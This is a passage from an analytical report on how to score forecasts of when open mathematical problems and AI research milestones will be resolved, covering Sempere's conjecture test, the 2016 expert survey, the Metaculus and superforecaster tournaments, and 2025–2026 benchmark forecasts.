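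The proof requires that, among problems with the same known features, the time when observation stops is unrelated to when a solution would have come. A check date fixed in advance meets this condition, but an editor who removes problems from the list because they look hopeless violates it. An early check also cannot test what forecasts predict beyond the check date. Under this recipe, two forecasts that agree for the first ten years get the same score after ten years, however much they differ afterwards.

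The log score is minus infinity if somebody solves a problem at a time to which the forecaster gave zero probability. A raw Kaplan–Meier curve gives zero probability to any age between its steps, so a forecaster who uses one should smooth it or score whole decades instead of exact dates.

### Why the open problems have to count

Scoring only the problems that have been solved favors forecasts of fast progress. In the example, two of the ten problems were solved. The Brier scores on those two are 0.82 for the slow forecaster and 0.37 for the fast one, which reverses the result for all ten. The log scores are −9.3 and −6.5, which means the fast forecaster gave the two outcomes about 16 times as much probability. The constant hazard that scores best on these two problems is 2/11, or 18% a year, and a forecaster using it would have expected more than eight of the ten problems to be solved.

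Scoring forecasts only after a problem is solved always favours forecasts of early solutions, because it leaves out the unsolved problems that would show them to be too optimistic. Arbesman gave even odds that P versus NP would be solved by 2024, and that forecast would still be unscored because the problem remains open.

### Sempere's 206 conjectures

The largest public test of such forecasts on open conjectures seems to be Nuño Sempere's experiment with Laplace's rule. In early 2023 he listed 206 conjectures from Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems, with the year of each, and predicted how many would be solved by each of the three dates when he planned to check. He left out conjectures too obscure to have a full article or a substantial section in another one, because their dates and any solutions would have been hard to find. Where several statements were equivalent, he kept the oldest.

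The expected number of solutions is the sum of the individual probabilities. Sempere found the likely range around it by simulation. The next table compares his 90% intervals with those for two constant hazards, calculated assuming the conjectures are independent.

| Check | Laplace's rule | Hazard of 0.01 a year | Half-life of 117 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three years | 6–16 | about 6 (2–10) | about 4 (1–7) |
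| Five years | 11–24 | about 10 (5–15) | about 6 (2–10) |
| Ten years | 23–40 | about 20 (13–27) | about 12 (7–18) |

After three years, a count of six or seven solved conjectures would be compatible with all three forecasts. If the count is six, the two constant-hazard forecasts have Brier scores of 0.0283 and 0.0284, while a forecast that gave every conjecture zero probability would score 0.0291. The log score is easier to interpret, but it favours the hazard of 0.01 by a factor of only 1.9. Each further solution multiplies that factor by about 1.7, so three disputed cases like the partly settled Jacobian conjecture could change it fivefold.

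Sempere plans to judge Laplace's rule by its 99% interval but gives 98% intervals, which are slightly narrower. They are 4–18 solved problems after three years and 20–43 after ten. Even if the 117-year half-life is correct, Laplace's rule has about an even chance of passing the three-year test. It would fail the ten-year test 98% of the time if that half-life is correct, and half of the time if the hazard is 0.01. The two constant hazards are harder to tell apart. Choosing whichever makes the count more probable would give the wrong answer more than a quarter of the time after three years, and about 15% of the time after ten.

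A total also doesn't show where the forecasts disagree. For a conjecture that is nine years old, Laplace's rule gives a 23% chance of a solution within three years, while a hazard of 0.01 gives 3%. For one that is 99 years old, both give about 3%. So most of the extra solutions that Laplace's rule predicts should be among the young conjectures. Counting solutions to young and old conjectures separately would test the forecasts better, and it could reveal a total that was right only because errors in the two groups cancelled out.

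The three-year check was due around January 2026, but neither Sempere nor anyone else appears to have published a result. Wikipedia's lists of recently solved problems can't replace the check, because Sempere's 206 problems are a filtered selection that may not have included a given solved conjecture.

If the rule fails, one repair Sempere suggests is Sevilla and Erdil's *A time invariant version of Laplace's rule*, which modifies the rule to fix a problem with applying it naively to events in time. This probably wouldn't help if fewer conjectures are solved than the rule predicts, because dividing time into ever shorter trials slightly raises the predicted number of solutions. Adding imaginary failures would lower that number.

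### Related problems

The intervals in the table are too narrow if one discovery can settle several conjectures at once. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge says his method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis. A list with separate rows for the two hypotheses would count one piece of work as two solutions. Keeping only the oldest of several equivalent statements doesn't prevent this, because the general version implies the original but isn't equivalent to it.

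In the extreme case, if the 206 conjectures came in groups of about four that were always solved together, the expected number of solutions would stay the same, but there would be only about 50 independent outcomes. With a hazard of 0.01, the 90% interval after ten years would widen from 13–27 to roughly 8–34, which overlaps heavily with the range for Laplace's rule. A forecaster can merge rows when one result would clearly settle them all, or at least report how many separate discoveries produced the solutions.

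Conjectures with no mathematical connection can also be solved around the same time because they share a cause, such as a new tool. If a forecaster thinks the hazard over the next ten years is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.03, the forecast should have one peak near 20 solutions and another near 53. An interval calculated as if each conjecture were solved independently leaves out this shared uncertainty.

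For the same reason, testing a forecast on several AI systems adds less evidence than it seems to. In Adamczewski's study of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, the best model settled 147. His other experiments settled only 13 more, though some of them covered just a sample of the list. A forecaster who was right about the best model would get little extra credit for being right about the others.

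### Solutions found by AI

The period of the three-year check ended just as AI systems were starting to solve many open problems. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (February 2026) reported that AI tools had helped settle around 100 of Erdős's conjectures, at first by searching the literature. If such a search shows that one of the 206 conjectures had already been solved by November 2022, Sempere's rule is to remove it from the dataset rather than count it as a success.

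Anyone doing the overdue check now should count only solutions that were public by January 2026. Counting solutions through the end of 2026 would compare almost four years of progress, including one year with far more capable AI, with a prediction for three years.

The later checks can't avoid the effect of AI. Suppose the hazard was 0.01 a year until 2026 and then rises to 0.019 because of AI. The ten-year count would be about 31, in the middle of the range for Laplace's rule, so the rule would look well supported even though it was wrong about how a problem's age affects its chances of being solved. The three years with little help from AI are too short to separate the forecasts. Ten years could be long enough, but the count will mostly reflect AI's effect on the hazard.

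One response is to publish two scores. The first counts every solution, whether by people or AI, and tests whether the forecast was accurate. The second tests the historical hazard by treating a conjecture solved by AI as censored on the day of the solution, since nobody will learn when people would have solved it unaided. The second score requires a record of what people and AI each contributed, which dates alone don't provide. *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a site that charts the share of resolved Erdős problems against AI releases, cautions that the release dates don't show which model helped with a problem, if any did.

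The second score also violates the condition in Jonkers and Van Wallendael's proof, because AI systems probably solve the easier problems first. In the earlier group of 50 easy and 50 hard problems, if AI solved all the easy ones tomorrow, the hazard from human work would appear to drop from 5.5% to 1%, even though mathematicians were working as fast as before.

The standard of acceptance can also change how individual rows are scored. If certification in Lean is enough, the Riemann hypothesis will count as solved at the five-year check in January 2028. A checker who waits for the Clay institute will mark it open, because the institute's two-year waiting period won't be over by then.

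### A backtest on the 2015 list

Sempere also proposes a test that doesn't require waiting for new solutions. Somebody could take Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems from 2015 and look up what has happened to each one since. They would choose the number of imaginary failures that makes Laplace's rule match the number of problems solved by 2018, then check whether the corrected rule predicts the total solved by 2022. Sempere was "pretty fed up" after compiling the first dataset, and looking up every problem takes a long time, so he didn't run the test himself.

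This backtest has become more valuable since he suggested it, because the period from 2015 to 2022 ended before AI contributed much to solving famous conjectures. The list also comes from an old version of the page, so nobody can add a conjecture because it was later solved. But the forecaster already knows some of the outcomes, so they should write down the formulas and the rules for borderline cases before counting.

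A made-up example shows how much the backtest could establish. Suppose the 2015 page listed 200 conjectures, all 50 years old. Laplace's rule predicts that 200 × 3/54, or about 11, would be solved by 2018. If only six were solved, matching that number would require adding 46 imaginary years of failure to the rule, because 200 × 3/100 is 6. The corrected rule predicts 200 × 7/104, or 13.5, solutions by 2022. A constant hazard fitted to the same six solutions predicts 13.7.

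A count near 13 would therefore support both corrected forecasts equally. It would show that the rate of the first three years had continued, but not whether a problem's chances decline with age. Six solutions are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. They are compatible with a true expected number from about 2 to 13, which puts the forecast for 2022 between about 5 and 29. An older version of the page would allow a longer test, if it listed enough conjectures. Pooling several lists from before 2022 would also help, if each conjecture were counted only once.

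## How forecasts of AI research milestones have turned out

No survival-curve forecast of an open AI problem seems to have reached its target date yet. The forecasts of AI progress that people have scored came from surveys of researchers, crowds of online forecasters and extrapolated trends. Most concern milestones, which are stated capabilities such as folding laundry or winning at poker, rather than problems that researchers had failed to solve for decades. Scoring them tests whether people can predict when AI will reach a given capability, and only indirectly tests whether past waiting times can predict it.

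### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, run in May and June 2016, of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Each respondent estimated when four tasks, drawn at random from a list of 32, would become feasible. A task counted as feasible once a leading lab could get it working within a year if it chose to. Some respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

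In February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the answers given in years. He compared publicly known AI capabilities at that time with the forecasts for the first five and a half years, because a system for a feasible task could still take a year to build.

| Median forecast for the first 5.5 years | Tasks | Judged reached |
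| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

In his judgment, AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, and he estimates that the experts expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. He also scored altered forecasts to test whether the experts would have done better by expecting faster or slower progress, or by swapping the dates between tasks.

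His method rounds most forecasts down. If a task had a 10% chance by year 5 and a 50% chance by year 10, he counted it as 10% at 5.5 years. Levermore thought this penalised the experts unfairly, but drawing straight lines between the stated points doesn't improve their score. It does shrink the differences from the altered forecasts:

| Forecast | Levermore's score | Score with straight lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
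| The experts' dates | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Every date 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both) | 0.23 |
| Every date 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Dates shuffled between tasks | 0.31 | 0.27 on average |
| The same 28% for every task | not scored | 0.22 |

A forecaster who expected nine successes, but had no idea which tasks they would be, would have done about as well as the experts (last row). The experts were good at predicting how many tasks AI would reach, but the evidence that they knew which ones is weak. Levermore's 0.31 for shuffled dates comes from a single, unlucky random draw. With his rounding, between 5% and 11% of all possible shuffles score at least as well as the real forecasts, depending on whether a forecast below 10% counts as 0% or 10%.

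The outcomes are partly a matter of judgment too. Levermore gives a 90% interval of 7 to 15 tasks reached. Two days after publishing, he changed his mind about StarCraft and explaining game moves, and the score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. The whole rise came from the explanation task, because the StarCraft forecast was 50%, which adds the same penalty whether or not the task was reached. Three months after the release of ChatGPT, he also judged that AI couldn't yet write a high-school history essay that would get high marks. Counting the essay as reached would raise the score to 0.24.

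### Trying a half-life on the same tasks

These 32 tasks allow a rough comparison between expert forecasts and forecasts based on waiting times. Using the 117-year half-life of mathematical conjectures, the forecast would have been one success in 5.5 years, for a Brier score of 0.29. The earlier list of AI challenges gives a better forecast. In mid-2016 it would have contained seven challenges, four of them solved, with a total of 174 years at risk. That gives a half-life of 30 years and about four expected successes among the 32 tasks over the same period, for a Brier score of 0.25.

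The experts beat both, mostly because they expected a more realistic number of successes. The comparison makes the list of challenges look slightly better than it should, since somebody compiling it in 2016 might have chosen different ones. On the other hand, the survey covered tasks that researchers were already discussing and that seemed neither trivial nor hopeless, whereas chess and Go entered the list decades before anyone could meet those challenges.

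With hindsight, a half-life of about ten years fits the 32 tasks. At that rate, AI should have reached about 16 of them by mid-2026. A forecaster could use the tasks as another reference class, for milestones that specialists consider plausible but not imminent. This class is probably no better than the earlier AI challenges for forecasting when the problem of eliciting latent knowledge will be solved.

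### Fast with questions, slow with games

Large errors in both directions offset each other in the total of ten. The next table shows the sum of the experts' probabilities at 5.5 years for each type of task, using the straight-line method.

| Type of task | Tasks | Expected | Judged reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions, explaining moves, sorting and coding | 6 | 1.8 | 6 |
| Images and video | 3 | 1.1 | 2 |
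| Translation and speech | 6 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Essays, fiction and songs | 4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Robots | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Mathematics and physics | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The experts were much too cautious about the first group and much too hopeful about games. Levermore similarly reads the results as showing faster progress than expected in text generation and coding, and slower progress in games and robotics. Grouping the milestones after seeing the results exaggerates the pattern somewhat, but six out of six is hard to explain by grouping alone.

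The date of the survey may explain part of the error. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, less than two months before the survey opened, and Atari games were a standard test of learning systems. Researchers would have expected further progress in games. Large language models didn't yet exist. Because a single technique later handled most of the tasks in the first group, the six successes are closer to one surprise than to six separate ones.

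Lack of interest could explain some of the missing game results. The experts gave an 80% chance that AI would beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds within 5.5 years, and Levermore found no sign that it had. Few well-funded labs have a reason to try, so the task may have been feasible for years without anyone showing it publicly.

### The tasks that have come due since

The ten-year forecast period ended in June 2026. For the same survey, Levermore's table gives a median forecast of ten years or less for 28 of the tasks, while Grace and colleagues write that respondents expected only 20 within ten years.

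The table of 28 uses only the respondents who answered in years and takes their median answer. Grace and colleagues also include the respondents who answered with probabilities. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average all the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. With this method, the forecasts for eight tasks rise from ten years or less to more than ten. Six of them end up barely above ten years. For example, the forecast for a convincing imitation of a Taylor Swift song goes from 10 years to 10.8. The other two rise much more, from 10 years to 14.8 for working out the physical laws of a virtual world, and from 8.5 to 17.6 for beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as a human plays.

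Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the curve-fitting and the averaging require judgment calls. Anyone who rescores the survey should therefore choose one version of the forecast before scoring it, because the choice could change whether the experts look right.

No newer scoring of the full list seems to exist, but four tasks are worth checking individually.

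The Putnam competition is a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. In 2016, the median survey respondent expected AI to take 35 years to match its best human entrants, and those who answered with probabilities gave this a 5% chance of happening within ten years. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human score was 90. The problems were public by then, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Even allowing for that, the median forecast was about 25 years too late.

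Proving top theorems had the latest median forecast of all, at 50 years. The full wording requires a system that can "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and that also comes up with the theorems. AI systems have now proved results of that standard, but it is hard to call this routine when GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of 68 selected Erdős conjectures in its benchmark run. People also came up with most of the questions.

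Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes how even a simpler version of this milestone is hard to judge. Its author predicted in January 2026 that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved a flurry of theorems, the author decided the prediction had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous on a closer look. Either way, the 2016 median of 2066 now looks far too late.

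StarCraft 2 is a computer game in which players manage an economy and an army in real time. The survey's median forecast for beating the best human players at least half the time was five years. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active players in 2019, but that is not the same as beating the best. It also received information about units directly from the game, while the survey specified a video of the screen. On public evidence, the forecast was too early, but DeepMind might well have met the full definition within another year if it had wanted to, in which case the forecast was about right or even slightly late.

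The experts were most clearly too optimistic about laundry. They expected a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as a store employee within 5.5 years, or by the end of 2021. In October 2024, the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding laundry, but more slowly than a person would. The milestone therefore remains open, and the forecast was at least several years too early.

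### Asking for a year or for a probability

As a group, respondents to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gave inconsistent forecasts depending on whether they were asked for a date or a probability. The clearest example is high-level machine intelligence, defined in the survey as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Respondents who named a year gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance. Those who named a probability gave a median of 30% within 40 years, when a consistent answer would have been 50%.

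If the hazard is constant, the first answer implies a half-life of 40 years and the second a half-life of 78. The two groups were random halves of the same population, so the wording alone nearly doubled the estimate. After adjusting for region, seniority and other features, Grace and colleagues found a smaller effect, with respondents who named years giving dates about 29% sooner than those who named probabilities.

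The effect is weaker for the narrow tasks. For fifteen of them, respondents who named a year gave a median of exactly ten years. If the two groups' answers matched, respondents who named a probability would have said 50% for ten years. They said less than 50% for seven tasks, exactly 50% for five and more for three, with an average of 42%. AI Impacts describes the later forecasts as consistent across most questions. Levermore checked ten tasks and disagreed because he found that only half fitted the pattern.

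But small differences between the two wordings add up over 32 tasks. Respondents who named years expected at least 18 tasks to be feasible by mid-2026, while those who named probabilities expected 13. A full rescoring could therefore show which wording works better. Grace and colleagues averaged the two because earlier forecasting research gave them no reason to prefer either.

One possible reason for the gap is that asking for a year implies the event will happen. Respondents have to name a date for a 90% chance even if they doubt the chance will ever get that high. When asked for probabilities instead, they can give a low one for every date. People also like round numbers, and "ten years" may mean little more than "not soon, but I can imagine it".

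Asking some people when machines would be able to do every human occupation, instead of every task, had an even larger effect. Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every occupation can't come later than machines that can do every task. Yet the median answer was 90 years for all occupations and 40 for all tasks. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 0.01% for occupations and 10% for tasks. The people asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made them think of all the details a machine would have to handle.

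The contradiction persisted in the 2024 survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do all tasks by 2042 and all occupations by 2098. Either date alone gives a very misleading idea of what researchers believe.

### The Metaculus tournament

Survey respondents spend only a few minutes on their answers and lose nothing by being wrong. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a forecasting tournament with prize money on Metaculus. Its 111 questions covered periods from six months to more than six years ahead, and 69 of them had a clear answer by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the site's combined forecast for each of those 69 when the question closed.

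Over all the questions, the forecasts were too high about as often as too low. By topic, they erred in different directions:

| Topic | Example | Forecasts of progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks | best score on a language or image test | too low |
| Computing | performance per dollar of the best graphics chip | too high |
| Research output | number of new papers in a subfield | too high |
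| Economics | market value of certain technology companies | slightly too high, possibly by chance |

Prieto doubts that the tournament results show AI's abilities growing faster than people expect and its effects on the world growing more slowly, because some of the measures have little to do with AI. The supercomputer rankings, for example, mostly cover machines that run physical simulations. The largest errors about computing came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, which he thinks pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners can probably explain.

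The forecasts contained some information, but not much. Their average log score was 0.70, where zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the range of answers. If the score uses base-2 logarithms, as Metaculus's scores can, the crowd typically gave the true answer about 1.6 times as much probability as an even spread would. The average for all questions of this type on the site was 2.17, or about 4.5 times as much probability as an even spread.

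Peter Mühlbacher, who works for Metaculus, thinks that comparison is a little unfair. Many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, while most questions on the site close much nearer to resolution. The crowd has also been called barely better than chance because only 70% of its forecasts beat one that spreads probability evenly across the possible answers. Mühlbacher objects to this too, since even someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice beats an even spread only two times in three.

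Prieto found no relation between the score and the time from a question's closing to its answer, and no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those under a year. This is encouraging but weak evidence that longer horizons don't hurt accuracy. If he measured the horizon in days, his 95% interval is consistent with the score falling by about 0.7 for each additional year, which would eliminate the crowd's whole advantage. Two years is also very short compared with the decades covered by a forecast for an open problem.

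### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. They included experts in each subject and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to get an answer. Both groups had badly underestimated AI:

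| What happened | Chance given by AI experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

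Better language models produced all four results, so the table is closer to one or two tests of the forecasters than to four. Treating the results as independent would make the experts' probability for the whole set about 65 times the superforecasters', which overstates the difference.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups' forecasts of AI test scores were too low, but they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million. General pessimism about technology therefore doesn't explain their low forecasts of test scores. Their overestimate for equipment that somebody has to build and pay for resembles the errors about robots in the 2016 survey.

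Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the trend formula. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple formulas do well on both. Even so, this is probably the best evidence from any of these contests for taking a mechanical forecast seriously as a starting point.

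Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had no clear connection with how worried they were about extinction by 2100, so the results can't be used to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters seem to have learned from such misses, but on one important test they overcorrected. SWE-bench Verified asks AI systems to fix real problems in software projects. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project reviewed its own scenario and reported that the best score was 74.5%, so only about a fifth of the predicted gain had happened.

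Respondents to a separate survey made nearly the same mistake. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the result as 80.9%. Even the scenario's figure for mid-2025 had therefore not been reached by December. The respondents were far more accurate on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine-learning research. The best score was 0.60 when they answered, they predicted 1.1, and the result was 1.13.

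The difference may arise because SWE-bench has an upper limit close to the scores being forecast, while RE-Bench does not. A SWE-bench score can't exceed 100%, and the last problems on a test are usually the hardest or the most badly written. OpenAI's o3 had just raised the score from 55% to 71.7%, and anyone who expected gains of that size to continue would have forecast too high a score.

Forecasters then underestimated the pace of progress again. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed, so progress that the experts had expected to take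 about five years took a few months.

*Hurtling through 2026* similarly reports that its author's mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

The comparison isn't complete for the panel's 2026 survey, which asked about the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. The best horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The experts' figure implies a doubling roughly every seven months. METR added an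 early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on 8 May, while the survey was still open, so people who had already answered did so without the most relevant new measurement.

The panel disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts put the chance around 81%, while another quarter put it around 30%. About a year later, a mathematician working with Claude developed a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If that counts as AI solving the problem, the lower group was much too cautious. If the AI has to work alone, the question is still open. The same forecast could therefore score well or badly depending on how "solve" is defined.

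### Revised forecasts

People often cite the surveys of machine-learning researchers as proof that experts keep underestimating AI. The median date for high-level machine intelligence has indeed come much closer:

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

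Portfolio gives the dates, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the numbers of respondents. The change from 2047 to 2042 means that researchers answering in December 2024 expected faster AI progress than those answering a year earlier. None of the forecast dates has arrived, so the change doesn't mean that 2047 was wrong. If machines reach that level in 2061, the 2016 survey will have been the most accurate of the four.

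Only the earliest date in the 2016 forecast has passed. Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within nine years, or by 2025. It didn't arrive by then, an outcome the forecast had implied was 90% likely.

Still, the researchers must have been reacting to progress and not to the passage of time. Someone who assumes a constant hazard has to move the median date one year later for every year without success, but the researchers moved theirs 19 years earlier in eight years. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date moved only two years earlier. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes this as the forecast becoming "about eight years shorter", which is correct for the remaining wait, but six of those eight years had passed between the two surveys.

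If forecasters use all the information they have, the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable. Three revisions in the same direction are a slight hint that the previous forecasts gave dates that were too late. But the respondents also changed. In 2016 the invitations went to authors at two conferences. By 2024 they went to authors at five conferences and a journal, and about 10% replied. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the latest survey because those companies now publish less.

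Researchers have also revised their forecasts for narrower tasks. Respondents to a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in* complains that experts in the 2022 survey predicted that several milestones were five years away when ChatGPT reached them within months, and that they did the same for at least one milestone AI had clearly already reached. The last complaint would be the most serious if true, because researchers who don't know what AI can do today are unlikely to predict accurately when it will reach later milestones.

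### Why late forecasts fail first

Forecast dates have mostly been too late for written tests and mathematics problems, and too early for robots, chips and anything else that people have to build or buy. They also look too early for games, though lack of interest may explain some of that. Forecast dates for software tests have been both too early and too late within a year.

Forecasts of AI milestones seem too late partly because people check them before the deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 50% chance of being reached by the end of 2030, and AI reaches five of them, one a year from 2026 to 2030. At the end of 2027, AI has reached two milestones, and none can count as missed until the deadline passes. The forecaster seems to have underestimated AI, even though AI will reach five of the ten by the deadline, exactly as forecast.

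Several of the examples have this problem. The question about gold at the mathematics olympiad asked for a year, so it resolved as soon as AI systems reached that level. If they had failed in 2025, the question would still be open and nobody would be praising the forecasters who doubted it. The best score on LiveCodeBench Pro never falls, so until the year is over it can only show that the experts were too cautious. *Hurtling through 2026* scored its forecasts five months early, when a prediction that AI won't do something could have been proved wrong but not yet right.

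Forecasts with a fixed date don't share this bias, and their results are more mixed. They include the 2016 tasks as Levermore scored them, the test scores in the 2022 tournament, and SWE-bench Verified in 2025. The 2016 experts expected about the right number of successes. The 2022 forecasters' predictions were much too low on three tests, and the 2025 forecasters' predictions were too high on one test and nearly exact on another.
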